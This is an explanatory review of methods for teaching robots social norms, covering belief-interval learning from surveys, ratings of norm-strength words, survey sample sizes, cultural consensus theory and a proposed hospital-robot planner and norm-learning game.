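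The third step is an average with weights p₁ and p₂, which add up to 1:

Bel(N)new = p₁ · Bel(N)previous + p₂ · Bel(N | d)

Plausibility changes in the same way. With an illustrative weight of 0.1 for each new answer, the first four answers might change a rule as follows:

| Answer | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | [0, 1] | 1.00 |
| Yes | [0.10, 1.00] | 0.90 |
| Yes | [0.19, 1.00] | 0.81 |
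| No | [0.17, 0.90] | 0.73 |
| Unsure | [0.15, 0.91] | 0.76 |

Every definite answer shrinks the interval by a tenth, whether it is a yes or a no. An unsure answer widens it a little.

If the weight stays constant, later answers count more than earlier ones. Suppose the ten people from the hospital example answer in the order seven yes, one no and two unsure. The final interval is [0.38, 0.92], but if they answer in the reverse order, it is [0.52, 0.95]. Giving recent answers more weight is useful when norms change. Sarathy (2019) argues in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty* that hard-coding a set of norms is not enough because norms change. But in a survey taken over a single week, the order of the answers is irrelevant.

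### Libraries, jogging paths and boardrooms

Sarathy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on permissions for a library and a jogging path, with 30 participants' answers and six actions per setting. Four actions appeared in both settings: running, sitting, walking and washing hands. To succeed, the algorithm had to track each action separately by setting, since running is fine on a jogging path but not in a library.

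In both settings, the intervals started wide and narrowed around the share of participants who had said yes. The results were very similar when the researchers fed in the data several times in random order.

This was an easy test. The algorithm never received the shares, but it received every answer the researchers used to calculate them, and a running average of 30 answers will end up near their mean. A harder test would have been to learn from 20 participants and predict the answers of the other ten.

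In the second test, two simulated agents walked from a library into a boardroom while receiving survey answers about what is allowed in each. One agent always knew which room it was in, while the other became unsure near the door and counted the evidence it received there toward both rooms. The table shows some of the results.

| Permission | Participants who said yes | Agent that knew the room | Agent that was unsure |
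|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | (not asked) | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

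For the agent that knew the room, all ten intervals based on data contained the participants' actual share. Where there were no data, the interval correctly stayed at [0, 1].

The unsure agent did much worse. Six of its ten intervals did not contain the actual share. It concluded that talking in a library is more likely allowed than not, although most participants had said the opposite. It also drew a conclusion about drinking in the library from answers about the boardroom.

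Sarathy and colleagues predicted this mixing of the two rooms and present it as a success in modeling how agents with different perception come to hold different norms. It is also a warning for robot designers, because most of the unsure agent's intervals were narrower than the other agent's. Evidence near the door counted toward both rooms, so the agent had more evidence for each, some of it wrong. A hospital robot that confuses a corridor with a patient's room could therefore learn wrong rules that look well supported. The researchers suggest that such an agent could compare its intervals with human consensus and use the differences to improve how it detects its context.

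### Disagreement and too few answers

Neither 2017 paper states the weights p₁ and p₂, but the published numbers suggest what they were. The intervals of the agent that knew the room are all about 0.37 wide, whether 100% or 32% of participants said yes. If each new answer had a weight of 1/30, then 30 answers would leave a width of (29/30)³⁰ = 0.36. So the width depends only on how many definite answers the algorithm has received, and disagreement affects only the position of the interval. (The first paper describes the remaining uncertainty as reflecting imperfect agreement among participants, which doesn't fit these numbers.)

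This property makes the interval more informative than a percentage. The next table shows what a weight of 1/30 would produce if the yes and no answers were evenly mixed.

| Share who say yes | After 10 answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | [0.14, 0.86] | [0.48, 0.52] |
| 100% | [0.29, 1.00] | [0.97, 1.00] |

A designer who sees "50%" can't tell whether the community is divided or whether only ten people have answered. If the interval is [0.14, 0.86], the robot should ask more people before it relies on the rule. If the interval is [0.48, 0.52], asking more people in the same community won't help, because they disagree. The robot might then ask the people in the room, or avoid the action if its job doesn't require it.

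The hospital example calculated by hand lacks this advantage. The width of its interval was just the share of unsure respondents, so ten people who all had an opinion would produce an interval of zero width. The algorithm avoids this by starting from ignorance and reducing it only a little with each answer.

The interval's width depends on a weight that the designer picks, so it is best for comparing rules with one another, not for measuring the survey's accuracy. After 100 answers the width would be about 0.03, while the usual 95% margin of error for an evenly split sample of 100 people is roughly 10 percentage points on either side.

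### Reusing the algorithm for polite requests

*Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* (Wen, Siddiqui and Williams, 2020) applies the algorithm to a different problem, understanding indirect requests. A robot that hears "Can you get some noodles?" has to work out that the speaker probably wants noodles and isn't asking about its abilities. The researchers had 163 online participants write down what such sentences might mean. Another 37 people then judged possible meanings in a laboratory while imagining that they were or weren't a waiter, in a restaurant or at a friend's house.

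In the 2017 work, each context was a single label, such as "library". Wen and colleagues allowed several conditions at once, or none, so that the robot could learn one rule for waiters in general and another for waiters in restaurants. More specific rules had less data, with 74 sets of answers for rules with no conditions, about 37 for rules with one and between 17 and 20 for rules with two.

They kept the rules whose interval midpoints met a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, they kept 115 rules, and with a threshold of 0.81, they kept six. Of these six, two had no conditions, four had one, and none had two.

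This result is weak evidence on whether waiters in restaurants understand requests differently. The published interval widths are again close to what a weight of 1/30 would produce. At that weight, even if 20 people all agreed, the interval would be about [0.49, 1.00], with a midpoint of 0.75. No rule with two conditions could have passed the higher threshold, however strongly people agreed. Reducing the interval to its midpoint brings back the problem with percentages, because a low midpoint can result from either disagreement or too few answers.

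Wen and colleagues mention two alternatives, which suit different types of norm. A threshold on the lower end keeps only rules with enough evidence for them, and a threshold on the upper end removes only rules with enough evidence against them. A robot should do something that might bother people only if the lower end for the permission is high. It should obey a prohibition on a harmful action unless the upper end is low, because wrongly obeying usually does less harm than wrongly disobeying.

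The order of the answers also appears to affect the intervals. For "Can you get some noodles?" addressed to a waiter, 43% of participants accepted the reading that the speaker wants the waiter to buy noodles, and 43% accepted the reading that the speaker wants to convey hunger. The intervals differed, at [0.343, 0.610] and [0.308, 0.576] respectively, presumably because the yes answers came at different points in the sequence.

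### From survey answers to a working robot

The 2017 tests covered only permissions, with about 30 people per setting and six actions at a time. Prohibitions would have been harder, since participants in the recognition task had more trouble matching prohibitions to settings. The algorithm would still have produced narrow intervals for them, but the rules would probably have differed less between a library and a jogging path.

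Each norm type also has its own frame, and each participant answered questions about only one type. So a robot could end up with strong support for both "one may talk here" and "one must not talk here". A designer would have to check for such contradictions separately.

The papers describe the task as learning from observation, but the data were survey answers. The difference matters because Sarathy and colleagues would count a student reading in a library as a source that endorses reading there, and by the same logic a child who runs past the shelves endorses running. Watching people also reveals little about prohibitions, whereas survey participants said no to many actions. The source weights could reduce the child's influence, but all sources had the same weight in the tests, and the published procedure doesn't specify where the weight enters the calculation.

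Spoken statements are a more promising source, because people can say outright that something is forbidden. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) also uses Dempster-Shafer theory to combine evidence from many individuals, but takes that evidence from statements in ordinary language. It separates remarks about what people do, such as "People often run in the park", from evidence of what people approve of.

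In 2019 Malle and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the algorithm with him, wrote that there was still no solid computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. The algorithm is better understood as a way to store survey results with their uncertainty than as an account of how people learn.

The method also has to be told what the setting is. In the first test the researchers supplied the labels "library" and "jogging path", and in the second they supplied a number for how sure each agent was of its location. No robot used a camera to identify its location, and none acted on the rules it had learned. Wen and colleagues planned to load their rules into DIARC, a software system for controlling robots, and test how different thresholds affect how well the robot's conversations with people go.

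## Norm strength, consensus and how many people to ask

The 2017 algorithm recorded how much evidence supported a rule, but not how strongly people demand the behavior. It also gave no guidance on how many people to survey. Malle studied the strength of demand through the words people use for norms. Most work on sample size comes from anthropologists and interview researchers who were not studying robots.

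### Words for weak and strong norms

People who teach a newcomer a norm usually signal its strength by their choice of words. A nurse might say that visitors are "encouraged" or "required" to use hand sanitizer. Malle ran four online studies to test whether English speakers agree on how strong such words are.

In the first study, 120 people ranked 23 terms for either prescriptions or prohibitions by strength. On average, one person's ranking correlated 0.60 with the group's for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. Malle found similar agreement (0.68 and 0.72) in other data on how good or bad people consider various acts.

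In the second, almost 400 people rated shorter lists of terms on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings correlated 0.98 with the earlier rankings. Some terms appeared in two lists alongside different terms, and their average ratings differed by only 0.09 points, so a term's strength doesn't seem to depend on the rest of the list.

The last two studies asked people to imagine learning the norms of a community they were joining. In the fourth study, 190 people ranked eight words, then rated how strongly a community that uses each word wants its members to do something, or tries to deter them from it, on a scale from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). Malle kept the words whose averages were clearly separate in both tasks, which left five words for things a community wants done and five for things it tries to deter.

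| Prescription | Mean strength | Prohibition | Mean strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 5.36 | Frowned upon | 4.25 |
| Encouraged | 6.31 | Objectionable | 5.89 |
| Called for | 7.31 | Unacceptable | 7.31 |
| Expected | 8.87 | Barred | 9.47 |
| Required | 10.30 | Forbidden | 10.58 |

Three words from the third study fall between prescription and prohibition. "Permitted" leans slightly toward prescription, "tolerated" slightly toward prohibition, and "discretionary" is neutral.

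In the first three studies, people agreed on the prohibition words at least as much as on the prescription words. So vague wording probably doesn't explain the lower agreement on prohibitions in the listing task.

The scale works better for groups than for single remarks. Malle chose words whose average ratings differ reliably, but the published confidence intervals imply that individual ratings of "suggested" had a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the average for "encouraged" is only about 1 point higher. If one person hears "suggested" and another hears "encouraged", the second will infer the stronger demand only about 60% of the time. Ratings of "required" and "forbidden" varied about half as much, so a robot can rely more on those words.

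The finer distinctions between terms also vary by study. "Called for" and "expected" were indistinguishable in the second study but more than 1.5 points apart in the fourth. This may be partly because the question changed from how strongly an action is prescribed to how strongly a community wants it.

A designer could convert these ratings to the force scale from −1 to +1 by subtracting 1, dividing by 10, and adding a minus sign for prohibitions. "Suggested" would become 0.44 and "expected" 0.79, close to the invented forces of 0.4 for being quiet and 0.8 for answering a patient in the hospital example. "Forbidden" would become −0.96.

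This conversion assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, which Malle leaves open. A bigger problem is that each participant in the fourth study rated only prescriptions or only prohibitions. "Called for" and "unacceptable" have the same mean, but no participant compared them, so we can't use the scale to tell which norm is stronger when a robot must break a prohibition to obey a prescription. Researchers could find out by asking people which of two conflicting norms they would rather see broken.

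The studies also tested words without actions or settings. They provide a way to measure norm strength, but researchers still have to ask how strongly people demand silence in a particular ward. Malle and colleagues suggest using the words in the listing and recognition tasks, for example by asking separately what is "required" and what is "suggested" in a place.

### What each measure of consensus leaves out

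The share of people who list a norm depends on how many of them hold it and on how easily it comes to mind. Suppose everyone surveyed accepts a rule against eating in libraries, but only 30% think of it when they see a picture of one. If only 30% hold another rule but all of them think of it, both rules will have a listing consensus of 30%.

Free listing understates agreement. In the recognition task, about 95% of people accepted a scene's best-known prescriptions, while in the free-listing task an average of 37% listed each of the top ten. The two sets of norms differ a little, but people who hold one of these norms seem to list it only about two times in five. In 2020 Malle and colleagues called their listing figures "very conservative estimates of true consensus".

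Yes-or-no questions can err in the other direction. They suggest the norm to people who might not have thought of it, and they count someone who finds silence merely polite the same as someone who finds it essential. Some people also guess. If those who don't know the answer say "yes" half the time, the 83% acceptance of local prohibitions would mean that 66% know the prohibition and another 17% guessed right. The 95% for prescriptions would mean that 90% know them.

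Ratings can show how strong a norm is, but only if the survey reports their spread as well as their mean. Suppose 20 people rate how appropriate it is to take a phone call in a hospital lobby, from 0 to 9. If ten answer 4 and ten answer 5, the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If ten answer 0 and ten answer 9, the mean is still 4.5, but the standard deviation is 4.5. A robot that relays a call aloud will mildly bother or please everyone in the first case, and strongly offend half the people in the second.

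Researchers who study norms in parks and in communication call the strength of feeling about a norm its intensity and the level of agreement its crystallization. *Opinions as Norms*, a telephone survey about ways of communicating, follows a model by Jay Jackson and multiplies the two to get a norm's power. The product is convenient for predicting sanctions, but a robot should store the two values separately. A strong demand that many people don't share (intensity 0.9, crystallization 0.4) has the same power as a moderate demand with wider support (0.6 for both).

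*Norm Crystallization* (2009) proposes using van der Eijk's measure of agreement on a rating scale. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer, 0 if the answers are spread evenly over the scale, and −1 if people split between the two ends. It would clearly separate the two hospital lobbies.

The spread of ratings also includes noise, since people use scales differently and may change their answers from one day to another. A survey can separate this noise from lasting disagreement by having some people rate the same behaviors twice.

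It makes sense to use the methods in sequence. Asking people to list norms produces candidates, a recognition survey shows how many people accept each one, and ratings of the accepted norms show how strongly people demand them. The recognition survey should include norms that only one or two people listed, because many people may hold a norm that few of them list.

### How precise a survey of 20 people is

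Each share in the 2021 listing study comes from only about 20 people. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n people is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.37 and n = 20, this is 1.96 × √(0.2331 / 20) = 0.21. If 37% of the sample listed a norm, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 16% and 58%. The margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows:

| People asked | Margin for a share of 37% |
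|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

The study's overall average of 37% is more precise than this because it combines 80 norms, but it is probably a little too high. Malle and colleagues chose each scene's top ten norms from the same answers they used to measure consensus, so norms that people in this sample happened to name often were more likely to make the list. People in a new sample would probably name those ten norms somewhat less often.

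Twenty people are also too few to rank norms of similar popularity. Suppose 40% of a community would list one norm and 30% another. In samples of 20, the less popular norm would come out ahead about a fifth of the time, and the two would tie in about another tenth. With 100 people, the order would be wrong only about 6% of the time. (These figures treat the two norms as independent.)

Ratings need fewer people, because each answer carries more information. If raters vary as much as those in the American grid did (a standard deviation of about 2 points), 16 of them would give a mean within 1 point of the true value, and 62 would give a mean within half a point. Some datasets that robots learn from (covered in a later section) have only about three ratings per scene. With the same spread, their margin of error would be about 2.3 points.

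A designer can also use an experiment to find how many people to ask. DeBruine's *How many raters do I need?* provides a program that takes a large set of ratings and estimates how many raters are needed for their average ratings to correlate well with those of a very large sample. Its example uses ratings of facial attractiveness, but the same procedure would work for any norm survey with many answers per setting.

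Mean ratings can correlate highly with the true means even when some of them have large errors. Suppose the true means for different behaviors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so do different raters' answers about the same behavior. Means from ten raters per behavior would then correlate about 0.95 with the true ones. Any one mean could still be off by more than a point, enough to make a mildly acceptable action look mildly unacceptable. Ten raters might be enough to sort a hundred behaviors roughly from best to worst, but not to decide whether a particular one is acceptable.

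### Norms that a survey misses

A survey can also miss a norm entirely. If each person lists a norm with probability p, and people answer independently, the chance that nobody among n people lists it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a norm that 10% of people would list, the chance that 20 people all miss it is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. With 29 people, the chance that at least one lists it rises above 95%.

| Share who would list the norm | People needed for a 95% chance of at least one mention |
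|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

A single mention is weak evidence of a norm, since it could be a joke or a personal rule. If a designer counts only norms that at least two people mention, 46 people are needed for a 95% chance of finding a norm that 10% of people would list. Finding all such norms takes more people than finding one. If a ward has ten of them and a single mention is enough to count, asking 29 people would find all ten only about 62% of the time, and reaching 95% would take 51 people.

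Interview researchers often avoid such calculations and stop when further interviews add nothing new, a point they call saturation. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, tested this idea on 28 sets of free lists from 1,147 interviews, with topics ranging from fruits and holidays to scary things and the traits of a good leader. They defined saturation as the sample size at which one more person would add less than one new item, and estimated it for each set.

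The median number of people needed to reach saturation was 75, ranging from 15 for fruits to 194 for industries. Only five of the 28 sets reached saturation with the original interviewees. Most lists had many items that only one or two people mentioned.

The five lists about good leaders, teams and team players were probably the most like norm lists, because they also describe what people expect of someone in a role. People gave 6 to 10 answers on average, about as many as in the norm task or slightly more. These lists needed 78 to 189 people to saturate. Norm lists might saturate sooner, because 77% of people named a scene's most common prescription, while at most 50% named any one trait of a good leader or team.

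Saturation can also come too early when each person gives only a few answers. When Weller and colleagues cut every list to its first three answers, the median number of people needed to reach saturation fell from 75 to 16, because people's first answers are mostly the obvious ones. A survey that asks visitors for "up to three rules" of a ward would soon look complete but miss most of the rules.

Weller and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for the most salient items instead of all of them. They counted an item as salient if at least 20% of the first 20 people listed it. When people gave full lists, the first ten named more than 95% of the salient items in 26 of the 28 sets. When each person gave three answers, ten people named only 53%. In *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, Wutich, Beresford and Bernard accordingly recommend ten exhaustive free lists for finding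 salient items.

Ten people are probably too few to ask when learning norms for a robot. The first ten were among the 20 whose answers defined salience, so they were almost guaranteed to mention a high share of the salient items. By chance alone, an item that exactly four of the 20 listed had a 96% chance of being listed by at least one of the first ten. In a new community, the chance that at least one of ten people lists an item that 20% of the community would list is only 89%. An item that few people list can also still be important.

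The same arithmetic shows a weakness in a common stopping rule. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a proposal to analyze an initial set of interviews, for example ten, and stop when three more produce no new ideas. If 10% of people would list a norm, a sample of thirteen will miss it about a quarter of the time.

The advice to collect longer lists is sounder. Just giving people more time probably wouldn't lengthen their lists of norms, but prompting them might, for example by repeating their answers and asking what else is not allowed. Prompting would be especially useful for prohibitions.

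### When the community shares one answer

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a way to learn a community's beliefs from far fewer people. Their cultural consensus theory is for anthropologists who know neither the right answers to their questions nor which informants to trust. It estimates both from how often the informants agree with each other. It rests on three assumptions:

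1. Every question has one correct answer, which is the same for all informants.
2. Informants answer independently of one another.
3. Each informant has a fixed competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to any question.

An informant knows the answer to a question with probability D, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. With two options, half of the guesses are right, so the chance of a correct answer is D + (1 − D)/2. For a competence of 0.7, that is 0.85.

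Two informants with competences D₁ and D₂ give the same answer to a yes-or-no question with probability D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2. If M is the share of questions on which they match, then D₁D₂ = 2M − 1. One pair can't reveal both competences, but three people can. Suppose three nurses answer many yes-or-no questions about a ward's norms:

- A and B match on 86% of questions, so D_A × D_B = 0.72.
- A and C match on 72.5%, so D_A × D_C = 0.45.
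- B and C match on 70%, so D_B × D_C = 0.40.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D_A² = 0.81, so A's competence is 0.9, B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.5. With more people, no set of competences fits all the equations exactly, so a statistical method called factor analysis finds the closest fit.

Each informant's answer is then weighted by their competence. In an example from Romney and colleagues, two informants have competences of 0.8 and 0.2. If both answer "true", the probability that the answer is true is 0.93. If the more competent informant answers "true" and the other answers "false", it is 0.86.

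Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who took a 40-question true-or-false quiz. The competences they calculated without the answer key correlated 0.93 with those calculated with it. Using the responses of only four students, two good and two poor, the method got 37 of the 40 answers right.

They also calculated how many informants are needed. The table shows the minimum for settling 95% of yes-or-no questions.

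| Required confidence in each answer | Average competence 0.5 | Average competence 0.6 | Average competence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 29 | 17 | 10 |

The table's figure of nine informants for a competence of 0.7 follows from a short calculation. Each answer is right with probability 0.85 and wrong with probability 0.15, so each vote of lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A lead of three votes gives odds of about 180 to 1, which is more than 99% confidence. With nine informants, a lead of three requires at least six votes, and at least six of the nine will be right 97% of the time. Romney and colleagues warn against taking the table too literally, because adding one person can reduce the number of questions settled.

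These numbers are less encouraging for robot designers than they look, because they apply to a narrower question than a consensus survey does. If eight of nine nurses say that visitors must not sit on the beds, the model assigns a very high probability to this being the ward's norm. That probability doesn't show how many of the ward's nurses hold the norm, and with nine answers the share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

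The model also treats the ninth nurse as less knowledgeable, even if she has worked on the ward for 20 years and simply rejects the rule.

According to *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013), the method's estimates of competence vary by chance, sometimes substantially, even when people don't actually differ. The paper offers a test for whether the differences are real, which a designer should run before giving some respondents more weight.

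The most useful part of the theory may be its check on whether a shared answer exists. If everyone draws on the same beliefs, a single factor should explain most of the agreement, and everyone should be positively related to it. In Guatemala, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and average competence was 0.82. When 23 people classified the same diseases by whether they need "hot" or "cold" medicine, a traditional distinction there, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people were negatively related to the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that people there had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

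A designer could run this check on a recognition survey before loading its results into a robot. If the survey fails, asking more people the same questions won't produce a norm. The community may contain groups with different norms, or it may have no norm on the matter.

The check requires questions with fixed answers on a single topic. A survey that mixes hand hygiene with small talk could fail simply because the nurses who know the hygiene rules best are not the ones who know the customs of conversation best.

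### Choosing a number

The numbers below are for one setting, one role and one type of norm. The numbers for shares assume that opinion is evenly split, which is the worst case.

| Purpose | Method | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the norms that at least 20% would list | Free listing | 14 |
| Find the norms that at least 10% would list | Free listing | about 30, or 50 to catch nearly all of them |
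| Settle yes-or-no questions on which the community agrees | Recognition | about 10 to 25 |
| Estimate the share who accept a norm, within 10 points | Recognition | about 100 |
| Rank norms whose shares differ by 10 points | Listing or recognition | about 100 |
| Estimate a mean rating within half a point (0–9) | Ratings | about 60 |
| Detect a 20-point difference between two communities | Recognition | about 90 in each |
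| Detect a 10-point difference between two communities | Recognition | about 385 in each |

The sample sizes for comparing communities give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the true figures at two hospitals were 50% and 70%, a survey of 20 people from each would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the hospitals are alike. Ratings need fewer people here too, since about 63 per community are enough to detect a difference of 1 point on the 0–9 scale.

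Comparing many norms at once creates the opposite problem. If a designer compares two hospitals on 80 norms and the two staffs hold the same views on all of them, about four norms will still look different by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A second survey of just the norms that seemed to differ would remove most of these false alarms.

The number of people needed to list norms grows quickly with the number of settings and roles. A hospital robot that works in six kinds of rooms, with patients, visitors and nurses, needs both prescriptions and prohibitions for each of the 18 combinations of room and role, which makes 36 sets of norms. Collecting 29 lists for each set takes 1,044 lists. If each person fills in four, as in the 2021 study, the designer needs 261 people. The designer could reasonably start with the rooms where a mistake would do the most harm.

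A community smaller than these sample sizes needs fewer answers, because the margin of error shrinks as the sample approaches the whole group. For a share of 37%, asking 20 people gives a margin of about 21 points in a large population but about 12 in a ward of 30 nurses, and asking all 30 nurses removes it. Thirty answers from the ward are also more useful than several hundred from online workers who have never been there, because a larger sample of online workers only gives a more precise estimate of their own norms.

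## Correcting a robot's starting list of norms

A survey will leave a robot with an incomplete and partly wrong list of norms, however many people a designer asks. In 2020 Malle and colleagues proposed starting from such a list and having people correct it before the robot enters a real ward. In their plan, researchers identify the norms for the robot's role in a community and load them into a program without a body. People from the community then judge the actions the program proposes, and the program revises its norms. These rounds would begin in text, move to virtual reality and end with a physical robot.

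### The norm cube

The Starting Norm Base has the form of a cube with contexts, actions and deontic force along its three sides. Each filled cell is a norm that links an action to a context with a certain force:

N_k = C_i ↦ D_f(A_j)

Because force is a number from −1 to +1, one can also write the cube as a table of contexts and actions, with a force in each filled cell. The norms for one context form a slice of the cube. The table shows two slices for a robot that brings medication to a patient's room. The 0.3 for efficiency comes from Malle and colleagues, and the other forces are invented.

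| Action | Patient alone | Doctor present |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the medication | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Announce yourself before entering | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Be quiet | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Be efficient | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Interrupt the doctor | | −0.9 |
| Open the window | | |

The two columns are variants of one context. Malle and colleagues would begin with about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway, a nurse break room and a patient room, which the robot would recognize from photos or video (a later section covers learned scene models). The norms in a patient room also depend on whether the patient is alone or with a doctor or visitor. Designers can define some of these variants in advance, and the robot has to learn the rest as it works.

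It takes less work to survey the broad contexts and let teachers supply the differences. Surveying every variant separately would require many more lists, and most of them would repeat what people had said about the other variants.

The robot treats an action with a blank cell as irrelevant in that context. This keeps each slice small, but a blank can mean either that no norm exists or that nobody thought to mention one. Such omissions are more likely for prohibitions, which people are bad at listing. The robot in the table would therefore treat opening the window as permitted, even if people on the ward object to it.

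The cube also leaves out community and prevalence, which are both part of the group's own definition of a norm. A robot that moves to another hospital would need a new cube.

### Planning by the cost of violations

The planner builds on a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward for each such move. The robot looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that maximizes total reward. If the robot earns a reward only for getting the medication to the room quickly, the best policy is to drive in and drop it off.

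Malle and colleagues argue that norms give value to actions regardless of the states they lead to. For example, a robot can pass on the same information politely or bluntly, and people prefer the polite version. Politeness may also leave the listener happier, which is a different state. They answer that a robot relying on this would have to represent and predict people's feelings, whereas a robot with norms can be polite without knowing what politeness achieves. Their approach is closer to the standard model than this suggests, because a Markov decision process can also attach rewards to actions. It differs mainly in that the numbers come from what people demand of each other.

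The robot also needs a common scale for weighing efficiency against social norms. Time and energy are easy to measure, but the value of obeying a norm is often symbolic and can change. Malle and colleagues therefore treat efficiency as a norm, for example with a mild force of 0.3, and let people tell the robot how efficiency compares with other norms.

The robot gets no reward for obeying a norm. If it did, it could collect unlimited rewards by standing still, since it would always be obeying countless prohibitions, such as those against crashing into each object around it. Instead, it incurs a penalty for doing something prohibited or failing to do something prescribed. It therefore moves to avoid the penalty for not delivering the medication.

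Malle and colleagues give no formula for the total cost. The simplest version adds up the forces of the norms that a plan breaks, ignoring minus signs. With the forces above, the robot's options for delivering the medication cost:

| Plan | Patient alone | Doctor present |
|---|---|---|
| Enter silently and leave the medication | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Announce yourself and deliver at once | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.6 |
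| Wait for the doctor to leave, then announce yourself and deliver | (no doctor) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Turn back | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When a robot announces itself in a patient room, speaking breaks the norm "be quiet" and the extra time breaks "be efficient". The robot should announce itself if the patient is alone and wait if a doctor is there. If it knew only the broad context "patient room", it would interrupt the doctor.

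The totals are close, so the way penalties are added can change which plan the robot chooses. If announcing itself broke one more mild norm, with a force of 0.2, that plan's penalty would be 0.9, and the robot would enter silently. Several weak norms can therefore outweigh a strong one. In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues cite an algorithm in which the penalty for a violation grows the longer it lasts. If every five minutes of delay added another 0.3, a ten-minute wait would bring the total to 1.0, and the robot would enter silently past the doctor. Surveys about single norms can't show which way of adding penalties is right, so researchers would have to ask people to compare whole plans.

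Malle and colleagues also suggest a hard threshold, such as a norm force of 0.5, below which the robot must consult a supervisor before trading off norms. Taken literally, this means the robot would ask about mild norms and decide about strong ones alone, which seems backwards for a hospital. It would be safer for the robot to ask when even its best plan breaks a strong norm, or when two plans are nearly equally bad.

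### The Norm Learning Game

In the Norm Learning Game, a teacher from the community where the robot will work gives it a task, the robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects the proposal. In the first version, the teacher might write that the robot is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants Ms. Jones's medication taken to her room. Malle and colleagues expect at least three kinds of error.

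The robot may misidentify the context. For example, it might plan to announce itself while the doctor is talking because it has not distinguished the two variants. The teacher can name the context and point out the features that identify it.

The robot's starting list may be missing a norm. In one example, the robot doesn't know that it needs the chief physician's permission to pick up pain medication, and the teacher adds this norm to the set for that context.

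A norm may have the wrong force. Suppose the starting list gave announcing oneself a force of 0.5 and being quiet a force of 0.7. The robot would then propose to enter silently, because that violates the weaker norm. If the teacher replies that this is worse than announcing, the robot keeps both norms in its list and adjusts their forces. But the reply doesn't determine the new numbers. The robot could raise the force of announcing to anything above 0.7, or lower the force of being quiet below 0.5. A graded word helps. If the teacher says that visitors are "expected" to announce themselves, Malle's ratings of force words would put the norm at about 0.79, just above the 0.7 needed.

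Some corrections concern the order of actions, such as announcing oneself before entering. A single force can't express order, so Malle and colleagues point to linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after something else.

None of the three corrections would let a teacher tell the robot how many people follow a norm, for example that everyone is supposed to sanitize their hands at the door but few do. *Norm learning, teaching, and change* (Malle and Chi, 2024) lists this property, prevalence, as one of six that norms have in a person's mind.

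The game lets the robot make mistakes without hurting anyone, which is especially useful for learning prohibitions because people rarely break them in view of a robot. But the game reveals a missing prohibition only if the robot proposes the forbidden action. An efficient planner doesn't need a prohibition on juggling because it will never propose it, but it might well propose a useful shortcut, such as reading a patient's chart to find out whether she is asleep. The game's tasks should therefore be ones where forbidden shortcuts would be useful.

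### What the group tested

In 2020 Malle and colleagues wrote that a full test of their model was yet to come. The publication list of Malle's laboratory at Brown University, which runs to 2026, includes no title that describes one. The group tested some parts of the design separately.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Norm cube for a hospital | Proposal |
| Planner that weighs violation costs | Proposal |
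| Recognition of contexts and their variants | Proposal |
| Norm Learning Game | Proposal, with a virtual-reality version in development in 2020 |
| Learning from instruction and evaluation | Tested in simulation with programmed teachers |
| Teaching by people | Tested with a simulated robot |

The learning algorithm appears in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). An agent moves around a 5 by 10 grid of cells in five colors. One color marks the goal and others mark cells it must not enter, but the agent isn't told which. It keeps a reward estimate for each color, uses the estimates to plan its moves, and acts. A teacher program then either names the action the agent should have taken or scores the action it took.

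When the teacher names an action, the agent changes its estimates to make that action more likely. When the teacher gives a score f for action a in state s, the agent changes them to reduce

loss = −f · log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose it moved up, which it does 25% of the time, and the score is +2. The loss is then 2.77, and it would fall to 1.39 if the agent moved up 50% of the time, so the agent becomes more likely to do so. A negative score has the opposite effect. Because rewards belong to colors, a correction about one blue cell changes how the agent treats every blue cell.

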